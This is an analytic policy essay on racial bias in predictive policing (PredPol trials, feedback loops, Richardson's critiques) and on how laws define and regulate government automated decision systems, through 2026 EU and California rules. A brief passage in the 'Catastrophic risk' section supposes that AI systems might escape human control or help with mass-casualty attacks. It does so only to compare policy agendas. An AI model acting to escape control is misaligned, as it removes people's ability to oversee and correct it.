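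Brantingham argues that the effect of an officer's bias depends on whether the officer is dealing with a victim or a suspect. If the victim belongs to a group the officer is biased against, the officer will tend to play down the crime, perhaps by recording a burglary as vandalism. If the suspect belongs to that group, the officer will tend to exaggerate the offense. Police learn of most property crimes from the public, so Brantingham expects officers to play down crimes more often than they exaggerate them. The result would be too little policing of the group's neighborhoods rather than too much.

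He tested the effect on a forecast using a simulated series of 620 crimes. When he removed crimes at random, the model's estimates mostly stayed within their normal variation until about 20% were missing. Adding false or exaggerated crimes became a concern above about 5%.

These thresholds offer little reassurance about a police force with a record of misconduct. Brantingham spread the errors evenly and at random, which he admits is unrealistic, whereas officers who target certain streets produce errors in clusters. Even a bias smaller than the normal variation in one estimate can matter if it always favors the same streets, because it does not cancel out over many days as random errors tend to. Brantingham notes that a small error could move a place from twenty-first to twentieth in a ranking, and so onto a list of twenty patrol areas.

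Brantingham's argument about victims is stronger. Richardson and colleagues agree that manipulated statistics can lead to under-policing, but they consider over-policing of communities of color a far more serious civil rights issue. Brantingham's proposal also needs something to compare the records with, such as a victim survey detailed enough to cover individual neighborhoods. Few cities have such a survey. Without a comparison, a department might correct a known fault, such as a misused crime category, but would have to guess how large the others were.

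Richardson and colleagues are not entirely consistent about repair. They write that the difficulty of correcting the data may be "insurmountable", but also that predictive policing systems cannot produce valid results "without extensive independent auditing or other accountability measures." The second statement suggests that a system could be repaired, as long as someone other than the vendor and the police has checked it.

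### Software compared with human analysts

Police sent officers to supposed trouble spots long before they had forecasting software. Lum and Isaac concede that human analysts often used the same data and that this also led to discriminatory policing. They object that software makes the old bias look scientific and leaves no police chief clearly responsible for it. Even if they are right, a city deciding whether to drop the software needs to know what would replace it.

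Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a field trial to make that comparison. From November 2011 to January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. Each map came at random from either the software or a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

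The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between software days and the other days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on software days, but more crime occurred there. Arrests as a share of recorded crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the Foothill division and did not change significantly in the other two.

This is the best evidence that PredPol's maps did not make arrests more racially skewed than analysts' maps did, but it doesn't show that either set of maps was fair. Brantingham and colleagues say they could not tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and they did not measure stops or searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The trial also could not measure feedback over several years, because software days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions and added to the same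 crime records.

In the trial, patrols reduced crime by 7.4% on average with the software's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the software prevented more crime. Akpinar and colleagues report that a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. So few arrests can hardly drive a feedback loop through arrest data, though the patrols could still produce other records.

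*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares PredPol with conventional hot-spot policing in Baltimore. It treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and applies one reporting rate to every neighborhood. The simulation therefore leaves out the effects of the city's unlawful policing. The paper also cautions that the direction of the bias could reverse over a longer run.

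### Accuracy, cancellations and bans

A forecast can be unbiased and still be too inaccurate to be useful. PredPol's founders reported that in Los Angeles their software predicted about twice as much crime as crime analysts did. Reporters at The Markup later checked 23,631 of the company's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that people later reported, a success rate below half a percent. Crime is rare in any one small area during one shift, so even a good forecast would usually miss. Officers following the Plainfield forecasts would seldom have encountered the crime they were sent for, but without a comparison, the success rate doesn't show whether an analyst would have done better.

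Doubts about whether predictive policing works have ended some programs, whether or not bias was proven. Oakland budgeted $158,400 for PredPol software but gave it up. According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and worried about its effect on minority neighborhoods. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020, citing its budget. That June, Santa Cruz, California, one of the first cities to use the software, became the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing.

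PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which had already bought HunchLab, took over parts of the business. Predictive policing has continued elsewhere. Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that 32 British police forces had used place-based systems and 11 had used person-based ones.

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling them or evaluating their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" leaves room for dispute, since a department can say, as Chicago's did, that its officers never relied on the score alone. The ban generally does not cover place-based systems, even if they use records produced by unlawful policing.

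## Regulating automated decisions through public accountability

The EU's ban covers one practice and does not affect most police software. Richardson and her co-authors asked for broader measures in 2019. They wanted to limit the use of data from periods of unlawful policing and to enable the public to "know, assess, and reject" forecasting systems.

A consent decree could limit the data that police give to forecasting systems. Baltimore's, for example, could have barred the police from giving any such system the stops and arrests they recorded from 2010 to 2016. None of the agreements in the 2019 study had such a term.

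The Federal Trade Commission has imposed tougher requirements on private companies. In 2021 it made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete the models it had developed with users' pictures, after accusing the company of misleading them about facial recognition. In December 2023 it reached a settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Neither order is Richardson's work, since she joined the commission after the first and left eight months before the second.

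Under the same principle, a police department that gathered data unlawfully would also lose the model built on it. But the commission has no such power over police departments, and deleting arrest records can hurt the people the police mistreated, who may need those records to sue or to clear their names. A limit on use avoids this problem because it keeps old entries out of the software but leaves them available to defendants and researchers.

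### Two definitions

A law that regulates more than police forecasts must first define which systems it covers. Richardson (2022) offers lawmakers two definitions in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, which she developed in workshops with nine other researchers and practitioners. Earlier laws often listed techniques such as "linear regression" and "neural networks". She objects that judges, officials and the public may not know what these terms mean, and that the techniques will change. Her definitions instead describe what a system does for a government and how it affects people.

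Richardson's narrow definition covers "any systems, software, or processes that use computation to aid or replace government decisions", judgments or policy implementation that affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. She intends it for laws that ban systems or impose demanding duties such as audits.

The broad definition is meant to identify the automated systems governments use, for example through a task force or a compulsory inventory. Unlike the narrow definition, it includes tools that "analyze" or "augment" decisions, as well as effects on people's needs, behavior, residence and status. It lists 25 functions, from scoring and ranking to merging and calculating, while the narrow definition lists five.

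Richardson writes that a definition for restrictive laws should consist of conditions that a system must meet in full. Her narrow definition is looser than this because it ends by stating only that systems "can involve" predicting, classifying, optimizing, identifying or recommending. A system that did none of these could still qualify. In practice, the test is whether a system uses computation to aid or replace a government decision that matters to people.

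### Four test cases

Teacher evaluation systems easily meet this test. The most common type, the value-added model, estimates how much a teacher's students should improve on standardized tests and compares that with their actual improvement. Teachers are rated effective if their students beat the estimate by a set margin and ineffective if their students fall short by the same margin. Officials use these ratings in decisions about tenure, pay and dismissal.

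By 2014, forty states and the District of Columbia were using, testing or developing systems that linked teachers' performance to test scores. Research that Richardson cites found that a teacher rated effective one year had a 25% to 59% chance of being rated ineffective the next. Houston teachers who asked to examine their system learned that the code was a vendor's private property. A federal judge allowed their due process claim to go forward.

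Gang databases are harder to classify because they look like simple record-keeping. In Providence, Rhode Island, a former police policy listed fourteen weighted criteria for gang membership, and anyone with ten points or more went into the database. Admitting membership was worth ten points, so it was enough on its own. Richardson counts an officer adding up the points as computation. That stretches the word, since almost any form with a points total would then qualify, but most gang databases are software and would meet a narrower definition too.

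The consequences of gang databases are serious enough to justify including them in rules on automated decisions. A gang label can affect a person's housing, job or immigration case, and police usually have no duty to tell the person. Officers' discretion also shapes who gets the label. A 2016 audit of California's database found that 64.9% of the people listed were Latino and 20.5% were Black, while research suggests that at least a quarter of gang members nationally are white.

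Richardson would exempt email spam filters. They use computation to classify messages, but they do not inform government decisions, and they affect the public only when they fail. She would judge accounting software case by case. A program that only records payments is harmless, but others also help managers decide whom to lay off or which services to cut.

### Whether the definitions catch too much

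Businesses often object that broad definitions would burden harmless tools, usually citing spreadsheets. Richardson's best answer is a case from Idaho, where a formula in an Excel spreadsheet cut Medicaid benefits by 20% or 30% for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. A court found the cuts unconstitutional. A law that exempted all spreadsheets would not have covered the Idaho formula. In *What's in a name?*, Winters (2022) also defends broad definitions, arguing that a simple system can be as harmful or inaccurate as a complex one. He accepts that some users of simple tools would have to comply.

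The Idaho case is a good argument against exempting a type of software outright, but it doesn't show that every spreadsheet needs to be audited. Listing a tool in an inventory takes little work. If an agency had to audit every spreadsheet that aided a decision, it would have less time for the dangerous ones. Case-by-case exemptions help, but an agency may not know its duties until someone has ruled on its software.

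One solution is to define the technology broadly and the regulated decisions narrowly. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a federal bill, did this by attaching duties to "critical decisions" in areas such as housing, employment and healthcare. Congress did not pass the bill, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. Winters, B Cavello and Richardson each contributed to a 2026 collection of definitions from Aspen Digital, a technology policy program. In it, Cavello, who once advised the bill's Senate sponsor, cites Richardson's research as an inspiration for treating spreadsheets as potentially consequential.

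### Databases that create suspects

Richardson and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute extend Richardson's argument about databases in *Suspect Development Systems* (2022). They propose a category, the suspect development system, that does not depend on how advanced the technology is. It covers information technology that governments or private bodies build to manage vague social risks, such as violence or poverty, and that exposes the people it targets to more suspicion, different treatment and harsher outcomes.

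Chicago shows why Richardson and Kak wanted a category broader than predictive policing. In *Databasing Marginality & Enforcing Discipline*, they point out that the city's police announced the end of their predictive program while planning to revamp their gang database, which also marked people for extra scrutiny. A law limited to predictive policing could have covered the program but not the database. In 2023 a civilian oversight commission voted to end the database, a rare case of a public body rejecting a police system outright.

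They also argue that audits and impact assessments examine too little, and that reviewers should look at a system's technical, legal, economic, organizational and social features. According to research cited in Richardson's article on definitions, for example, Phoenix police raised their estimate of the number of gangs from five to more than a hundred in two years to attract federal money. In a purely technical review, an auditor could find that the database worked as designed and never learn why officers were adding names.

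The new category would be hard to use in a statute, though. Richardson and Kak call it deliberately normative, and harsher treatment is part of its definition. An agency could avoid regulation by denying that its system had that effect, and the argument about harm would have to come before any inspection of the system. Richardson's own definitions work better as law because they require only that a system affect important interests, for better or worse.

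### What the shadow report wanted from New York

In 2017, New York City council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of their automated decision systems. The council dropped that requirement and instead created a task force with 18 months to recommend policies. Task force members repeatedly asked which systems the city was using, but many agencies resisted or gave selective information about a single system.

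Richardson (2019) edited *Confronting Black Boxes*, a response with 26 contributors, including lawyers from civil rights groups and university researchers. They wrote it before seeing the task force's official findings, so it offers a rival set of recommendations rather than a critique of the task force's. Because it is a collective work, no single proposal in it can be credited to Richardson alone.

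The contributors wanted the city to publish a list of every automated decision system, without exception, with its purpose and technical details. The public would be able to challenge an agency's decision to exempt a system from the rules. Agencies would have 20 days to explain an automated decision to anyone who asked, or five business days for critical matters such as eligibility for benefits.

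Before acquiring a system, an agency would have to assess its likely effects and respond to public comments. It would refuse contracts that let a vendor use trade secrecy claims to avoid independent testing, and it would not cover a vendor's legal costs if the system caused harm. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that Richardson separately urged the city to use its purchasing power as leverage.

If a system proved harmful or discriminatory, the agency would have to stop using it immediately if a comparable process without automation existed. If none existed, the agency would have to redesign the system with people from the affected communities. The contributors also called for a right to sue when an agency's system caused an injury.

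Some proposals ruled out particular uses. Schools would not adopt facial recognition until there was more research and regulation. Jails would not use arrest data or gang labels to decide who could get care or join programs such as literacy classes. The jail proposal is close to the data limit that Richardson and her co-authors wanted for predictive policing, since it keeps questionable records out of a decision instead of trying to clean them.

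The proposals also shift the burden of proof to the agency. If a system affected a protected group differently enough from others, the agency would have to stop using it or show publicly that it was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. But the suggested threshold, a rate that "varies by four-fifths or more", needs redrafting. Under the usual American employment guideline, a disparity is suspect when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. A program that accepts 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants fails that test because the ratio is 70%. Read literally, the New York version would not apply until the Black rate fell to 10%, though the contributors presumably meant the stricter rule.

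*New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force Report* (2019) was only advisory. Mayor Bill de Blasio released it with an order creating an algorithms officer, which Richardson dismissed in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) as an attempt "to seem like they did something". The council later adopted part of what the contributors had wanted. A 2020 law made the police disclose their surveillance technology and take public comments, and a 2022 law requires agencies to report on their algorithmic tools, but neither law gives the public a veto.

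### Whether technical fixes are enough

An agency could meet many of these demands by testing its software and correcting any disparities. However, Richardson (2022) argues in *Racial Segregation and The Data-Driven Society* that segregation affects the data that software learns from, the problems developers choose to solve and how people evaluate the results. She concludes that mainly technical remedies, including audits, cannot meaningfully redress harm that comes from structural inequality.

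In 2014 Boston introduced school assignment software meant to give students better choices closer to home. A 2018 evaluation found that it had intensified segregation in the city's schools. In a segregated city, software that uses distance from home can separate students by race even if it works correctly and has no data on their race.

The same case shows that audits are useful, because an evaluation was needed to reveal the failure. Richardson's essay is therefore compatible with the shadow report's demand for audits. An audit can reveal that a city's software is making segregation worse, but it cannot provide good schools in neighborhoods that lack them.

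Researchers who favor technical fairness would answer that people can reduce a disparity once they have measured it, without waiting for society to change. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which Richardson cites in her article on definitions, is a strong example. It examined software used in American healthcare that used patients' predicted costs to measure how sick they were. Because less money went to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

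That technical repair brought a large benefit, and Richardson's argument about root causes is no reason to refuse it. But it was possible because medical records contained better measures of illness than cost was. Police rarely have a comparable measure of unrecorded crime, so the method is less promising for the forecasts Richardson studied.

### Voluntary principles and risk regulation

Supporters of voluntary principles value them because governments and companies can adopt them before legislators agree on a law, revise them as technology changes and use them across borders. Examples include New Zealand's Algorithm Charter and Singapore's model framework for AI, both from 2020. A police chief could likewise stop using data from a period of unlawful policing without waiting for a court.

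Voluntary commitments can do some good. PredPol chose to leave drug offenses out of its forecasts, which removed one source of bias. But residents could not enforce that choice, and a police department that hides its misconduct is unlikely to volunteer limits on the data affected by it.

Risk regulation, the approach taken by the EU's AI Act, imposes binding duties and reserves the strictest for systems that could do the most harm. Its supporters argue that this protects people without burdening low-risk tools such as spam filters, and tells developers in advance what they must do. Richardson's narrow definition has a similar aim, but she would give the public a larger role. For instance, the Act requires an EU database of high-risk systems but puts police systems in a section that the public cannot see, while the New York contributors wanted no such exception.

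### Catastrophic risk

People who work on catastrophic AI risk start with harms that no court could put right afterward. AI systems might escape human control, or help someone carry out an attack that kills millions. If a loss would be permanent and could affect everyone, even a modest chance of it justifies acting early. People usually turn to civil rights law after they have been harmed, which would be too late in this case.

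In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argue that taking doomsday risks seriously is no reason to stop discussing present harms. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that other AI risks are as important as extinction and much more urgent, and that people will be able to misuse AI long before an AI system could do comparable damage by itself.

A search found no statement by Richardson on catastrophic AI risk, and the views of organizations she has worked for can't be assumed to be hers. In her article on definitions, she criticizes policymakers for looking toward "the retreating horizon of systems still-to-be-created", a phrase she takes from other researchers, while overlooking systems already in use. But her subject there is how governments define and regulate technology, and she doesn't mention extinction or loss of control.

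The two agendas compete for legislators' time, but they have much in common. Many people concerned about catastrophic risk want developers to show that a powerful model is safe before they release it. The New York contributors likewise wanted agencies to assess a system before acquiring it and to justify any large disparity. Both groups would sometimes reject a system altogether. By contrast, work on technical fairness often assumes that a system will be used, and voluntary principles let the user decide whether to use it.

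They are more likely to disagree about who should have the power to refuse. Residents can judge whether they want more patrols on their street, but they can't easily test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. That decision needs specialists, who may have little contact with the public.

Public control also has a weakness in policing. Most voters in a city might want a system that harms a minority, especially if those voters seldom deal with the police. A right to reject software would not protect that minority. The right to sue and the rules on disparities are essential to Richardson's approach because they let people challenge a system that the majority supports.

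### The law in 2026

The EU has adopted detailed duties for high-risk systems, but they do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them. The duties for systems used in areas such as policing, hiring and public benefits moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

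The General Data Protection Regulation gives Europeans a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Separate EU rules govern how police handle personal data.

California's rules on automated decisions give consumers the right to learn about businesses' use of the technology for significant decisions and, in many cases, to opt out. The state's privacy agency completed the rules in September 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using the technology for such decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

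For the Aspen Digital collection, Richardson analyzed California's definition, which covers technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business falls outside the rules if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Spreadsheets, databases and spam filters are exempt only if they do not replace human decisions. Industry groups still complained that the definition was too broad and vague.

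Richardson thinks the detailed wording will make it harder for businesses to excuse noncompliance. But the definition is much narrower than either of hers, because it leaves out systems that only aid a decision. A business that could prove its staff never relied on the software alone might avoid the rules entirely. The rules do not cover police departments, which are not businesses.
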